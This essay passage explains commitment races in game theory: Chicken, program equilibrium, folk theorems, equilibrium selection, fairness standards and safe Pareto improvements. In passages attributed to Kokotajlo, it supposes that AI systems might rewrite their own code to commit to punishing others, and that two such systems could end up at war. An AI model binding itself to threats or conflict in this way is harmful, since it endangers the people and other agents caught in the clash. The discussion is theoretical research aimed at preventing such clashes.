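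"Early" here refers to how little an agent knows about the other when it commits, not to clock time. If a driver works out that her opponent is bound to go straight, her best reply is to swerve, just as if she had seen him throw his steering wheel out of the window. She may therefore do better to commit before she thinks about him at all. But she would then be committing with the least information, and if both drivers do this, they may lock in a crash.

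Kokotajlo mainly worries about AI systems, which might bind themselves by changing their own code. People rarely fight, but he thinks this is partly because they have reputations to protect, and AI systems may have less reason to protect theirs. He is not certain that the problem is big. He says he once resolved to be updateless from then on, and is now glad that he couldn't commit to anything at the time.

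Being updateless doesn't remove the conflict between agents, although an updateless agent seems to have no need to hurry, because it can always follow the policy that was best by its earlier beliefs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* accepts that this could save an agent from a commitment it made only because it had overlooked something. But suppose a driver's policy is to watch the other car and do the opposite. She will never crash, but an opponent who foresees her policy will go straight and leave her with 1. If her prior makes such opponents likely enough, and stubborn ones rare enough, her best policy is to go straight whatever she sees. Her opponent may reach the same conclusion about her, which puts them back in the version of Chicken where both commit at once.

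Two exact copies of one agent could avoid the crash. They would know they were going to act alike, so both would swerve and get 3. But updateless agents with different priors can't be sure they will act alike, so each may follow the policy that is best by its own prior and crash.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), a more recent attempt to solve the problem, originally argued that an agent could resist another's influence by not simulating that other agent before committing. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The remaining, more modest claim is that the proposed method could stop a small overlap between two agents' demands from escalating into disaster.

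### Commitments that respond to other commitments

Agents have more ways to avoid a clash if their commitments can depend on one another. *A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) shows why such commitments need careful wording. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, they cannot both keep their promises. If two players in a prisoner's dilemma each promise to do whatever the other does, they can keep their promises by both cooperating or both defecting, so the promises don't determine which they will do.

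Kalai and colleagues avoid both problems by making each commitment respond to the other side's commitment rather than to the resulting act. In their example, a divorcing couple can each hire a flexible or a tough lawyer. A tough lawyer is always aggressive, while a flexible one cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards a tough one. Whatever one spouse does, the other can do no better than to hire a flexible lawyer, and if both hire one, the lawyers cooperate.

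In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz generalized this idea and called it program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an act. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. With the payoffs used earlier, two players who both submit this program get 2 each. If one of them submits a different program, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1.

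*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* points out that even a CDT agent can cooperate in this way, because the program it submits causally affects what the other program does. The simple version is fragile, since two programs that differ by a single space will defect against each other. More robust versions cooperate if they can prove that the other program will cooperate too.

In Chicken, both drivers could submit a program that swerves if the other program is identical and goes straight otherwise. They would get 3 each, and a driver who submitted anything else would get at most 1. But if one driver submits this program and the other submits one that always goes straight, they crash. Programs that can read each other also make threats easier to believe. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes that this transparency may make aggressive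 commitments more attractive, although it also lets agents verify cooperative ones.

### Almost any outcome can be an equilibrium

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own choice. A folk theorem shows that a very wide range of outcomes can be equilibria. Kalai and colleagues prove one for every game with two players and finitely many acts. For each such game, they construct a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria include every outcome, and every lottery over outcomes, that gives each player at least what the other cannot prevent them from getting. The commitments are voluntary, so either player may ignore the devices and play the original game.

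To use a device, each player names a lottery, a fallback act and a number between 0 and 1. If both name the same lottery, the devices add the two numbers and use the fractional part of the sum to draw the outcome. For example, suppose both drivers name a lottery in which the first driver goes straight if the fractional part is below 0.5, and the second goes straight otherwise. If they pick 0.7 and 0.6, the fractional part is 0.3, so the first driver goes straight. If one driver picks a number at random, every fractional part is equally likely, so the other can't rig the draw.

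If the players name different lotteries, they perform their fallback acts. In equilibrium, each player chooses the fallback that would hurt the other most. In Chicken, that fallback is going straight, so a driver who rejects the agreed lottery gets a payoff of at most 1.

Players can do better with a joint random draw than when each program randomises separately, as in Tennenholtz's model. Kalai and colleagues describe a game in which a player gains 10 if the other gives way. The best equal outcome under Tennenholtz's result is worth 3⅛ to each player, but if a joint draw decides who gives way, each can expect 5.

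In Chicken, a driver can always get 1 by swerving. The equilibria with commitment devices therefore include all of these:

| Lottery that both drivers name | Expected payoffs |
|---|---|
| Both swerve | 3, 3 |
| First goes straight, second swerves | 4, 1 |
| First swerves, second goes straight | 1, 4 |
| Equal chances that one or the other goes straight | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Both swerve with probability ⅓, crash with probability ⅔ | 1, 1 |

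Even the last is an equilibrium, because neither driver can get more than 1 by being the only one to reject the lottery. So the ability to commit makes the best outcomes possible, but doesn't determine which one the drivers reach. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their equilibria require a lot of coordination. They compare the players to a buyer and a seller in an office with countless contracts, where no sale takes place unless both sign the same one. If the two can talk first, they will probably agree on which contract to sign.

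*A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013) later extended this result to players with private information. In *Commitment Design*, a preliminary paper, Xiong (2018) offers a proof that a suitable protocol can always secure a Pareto-efficient outcome, one where no player can be made better off without making another worse off. That would rule out the last two lotteries in the table. But the first three outcomes are all efficient, and the drivers disagree about which is best.

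DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) observe in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* that research on programs of this kind has focused on equilibria, not on what happens when players fail to coordinate on one. Predicting whether two committed agents will clash therefore also requires an account of how they would select the same equilibrium.

### Focal points and theories of selection

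In 1960 Thomas Schelling reported asking people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if they couldn't communicate. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon. He called this kind of answer a focal point, meaning one that people choose because they expect others to find it obvious too. Similarly, if two drivers both know a custom that the car going uphill has priority, they can use it to decide who swerves. Using focal points this way assumes that the agents find the same features of their situation striking, which is reasonable for people from one city but less so for agents with little in common.

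John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten tried to replace such customs with a principle. Their book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) presents a theory meant to select one equilibrium for every game. Suppose a crash would be worse for the second driver than for the first, so that his payoff from it is −1 instead of 0. For each equilibrium in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves, the theory multiplies the amounts that the two drivers would each lose by being the only one to change course. The product is 1 × 2 = 2 if the first driver goes straight and 1 × 1 = 1 if the second does. The theory selects the equilibrium with the higher product, so the driver with more to lose from a crash swerves.

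In the original game the two products are equal. Because the theory treats players in identical positions alike, it selects the equilibrium in which each driver goes straight with probability ½. They then crash a quarter of the time, and each has an expected payoff of 2. If a driver expects the other to follow this advice, going straight and swerving are both worth 2 to her, so she has no reason of her own to randomise with the right probability.

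Harsanyi and Selten's theory can prevent a clash only if both agents know each other's payoffs and accept the theory. Their theory gave priority to an equilibrium that is better for everyone over one that is less risky, but in 1995 Harsanyi published a new theory that dropped this priority. Two players who followed different versions could fail to coordinate.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* calls equilibrium selection an "arguably unsolvable problem" and cites a 1996 theorem by Henk Norde and colleagues. They proved that a theory has to allow every Nash equilibrium, and so can't select among them, if it meets three conditions. It must recommend something in every game, and it must recommend that a lone player maximise utility. Also, if some players have already committed to their parts of a recommended outcome, it must still recommend that the others play theirs. A theory that does select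 among equilibria, like Harsanyi and Selten's, must therefore give up at least one condition. The third seems the easiest to give up, but it also matters most to agents who commit at different times.

### Fairness and penalties for unfair demands

Agents might also agree to divide their gains fairly, but there is more than one standard of fairness. Suppose Ann and Ben can share $100 if they agree on how to divide it, and get nothing otherwise. Every dollar is worth the same to Ann, while Ben has no use for more than $50. The solution John Nash proposed in 1950 maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $50 each. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution of 1975, their gains are in proportion to the most each could get, here $100 and $50, so Ann gets $66.67 and Ben gets $33.33.

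Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each bind themselves to punish anyone who demands more than a fair share. One judges fairness by Nash's standard and the other by Kalai and Smorodinsky's. When they meet many years later, they end up at war. If Ann and Ben each insist on the standard that favours them, their demands total $116.67 and they get nothing.

A milder policy is to reject an unfair demand only often enough to make it unprofitable. If Ben thinks Ann's fair share is $50 and she demands $66.67, he can accept with probability 0.74. Her expected share is then $49.33, slightly less than the $50 she could have had for certain. Ben's expected share falls to $24.67, but this is still better for him than always refusing.

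*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions* objects that this works only if the other side adopts the same policy or adjusts its demands to suit it. Ann may refuse to adjust, for the same reason that Ben won't adjust his standard to hers. The two can't rely on sharing a decision theory either, because they may still model the situation differently. The best way to bargain also depends on whom an agent expects to meet, so agents with different histories may learn to bargain differently.

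The essay also considers a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky for bargainers who disagree about what is fair. Each starts with the division they consider fair, then offers a series of divisions that are worse for both sides, but mostly for the one making the offer. Suppose each step costs the person who concedes $10 and the other person $1. Ann and Ben meet at about $48 for her and $31 for him, and waste the remaining $20 or so. Neither gains by holding out for a favourable standard, since Ann would have got $50 by accepting Ben's standard, and Ben $33.33 by accepting hers. In Yudkowsky's illustration, each step costs the person who concedes 2 and the other person 1. With those costs, Ann would get about $33 and Ben $17, and half the money would be lost.

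Ann and Ben can use this procedure without agreeing about fairness, but both must agree to use it. Ann may decline if she is confident Ben would otherwise back down. She may also worry that he will demand more once he knows the procedure will protect him from the worst outcome. He could promise not to, but she would have to verify what he would have demanded without the procedure, which is harder than checking an ordinary promise.

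### Improving every outcome without choosing one

Oesterheld and Conitzer (2022), in *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing*, consider players who delegate a game to representatives and trust them to play it well. The players can jointly instruct their representatives to ignore some of the available strategies and to value the outcomes differently. Such instructions are a safe Pareto improvement if they leave every player at least as well off as the original game would have, however the representatives would have played it. The players therefore don't have to predict or agree on how that game would have gone.

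Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use what they call a token game. In the drivers' case, with payoffs treated as money, both drivers first bind themselves to swerve on the road, which earns them 3 each, and then to make payments based on what each secretly writes on a piece of paper, "straight" or "swerve". The payments leave each driver with what the written acts would have earned on the road. If both write "straight", each gives up 3, and 6 is left over. If only the first driver does, the second gives up 2, the first receives 1 of it, and 1 is left over. The leftover money goes to an outsider who bought the right to it in advance.

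If the outsider thinks each driver is equally likely to write either word, this right is worth (6 + 1 + 1 + 0) ÷ 4 = 2. The drivers sell it for 2 and take 1 each.

| What the drivers write | Payoffs in ordinary Chicken | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both "swerve" | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |
| First "straight", second "swerve" | 4, 1 | 5, 2 |
| First "swerve", second "straight" | 1, 4 | 2, 5 |
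| Both "straight" | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every payoff has risen by 1, so the drivers have the same reasons for and against each choice as before. If they choose as they would have on the road, each gains 1 whatever happens. Even two drivers who are each sure the other would swerve can accept the agreement, although they couldn't have agreed on who should go straight. If both then write "straight", they get 1 each and nobody crashes.

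The drivers don't need an outsider if the game contains an outcome that is worth more in total but nobody would choose. Suppose the second driver could also concede, which would give the first driver 8 and himself nothing. He would never do this on his own, because swerving is always better for him. But the two could commit to his conceding and divide the 8, which is enough to cover the amounts in any row of the table.

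This approach requires less agreement than the others, but it still requires some. The drivers must believe that they would play the new game just as they would have played the old one. They also need a way to enforce the joint commitment, and they must make it before either driver makes an individual commitment on the road. Sauerberg and Oesterheld add three conditions for selling to an outsider: the drivers must make no other commitments before the sale, the buyer must have no influence on how they play, and the drivers must learn nothing about each other from the price. They suggest keeping the proceeds in escrow so that the drivers don't learn the price until they have played.

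When several improvements are possible, the drivers also have to agree on one. They could share the 2 equally, or the first could take 1.5 and the second 0.5, and both would gain either way. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested different kinds of improvement on 50,000 random games of each size, from three to nine acts per player. Allowing payments between players made token games much more effective, but it also tended to make choosing an improvement a harder bargaining problem, because players can use payments to shift gains from one to the other.

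This second bargaining problem is probably less dangerous than the first, since if it fails, the players are at worst left with the original game. DiGiovanni and colleagues study one such method, in which programs renegotiate when they would otherwise fail to coordinate, and prove a bound that renegotiation can't guarantee to improve on. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) develops the general theory of how to infer that one game is a safe improvement on another.

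### One strategy for every agent

Meacham suggests in a footnote that cohesive decision theory could coordinate different agents in the way that it coordinates one agent's acts at different times. A global comprehensive strategy assigns a comprehensive strategy to every possible agent. Its value is

GCoEU(G) = Σ cr(oupᵢ) × Σ oupᵢ(w : G) × u(w)

Here G is the global strategy, and each oupᵢ is a candidate for the objective ur-prior, the prior every agent ought to start from. As in the second version of cohesive decision theory, the agent weights the candidates by its present credence, cr. It then finds the global strategy with the highest value and carries out its own part of that strategy.

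The theory presupposes an objective ur-prior. Meacham includes it to avoid choosing one agent's priors over another's. If he is right that agents could use such a prior, and they agree on what it is, they can't crash merely because they started from different beliefs.

But the formula contains only one utility function, u, and Meacham doesn't specify whose it is when agents want different things. If each driver uses their own, the first driver's best global strategy is for her to go straight and the second driver to swerve. The second driver's best global strategy is the reverse. Each does their part of their own best strategy, so both go straight and crash, even though they agree about every probability.

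They could instead both try to maximize the sum of their payoffs. Both swerving is then the best outcome, with a total of 6, so each driver swerves. This requires a common scale for measuring their payoffs, and each driver must care about the other's payoff as much as their own. If both swerving were worth only 2 to each driver, the two outcomes in which one driver goes straight would tie for best, with a total of 5. Even though the drivers would share a goal, they could still crash if they broke the tie differently.
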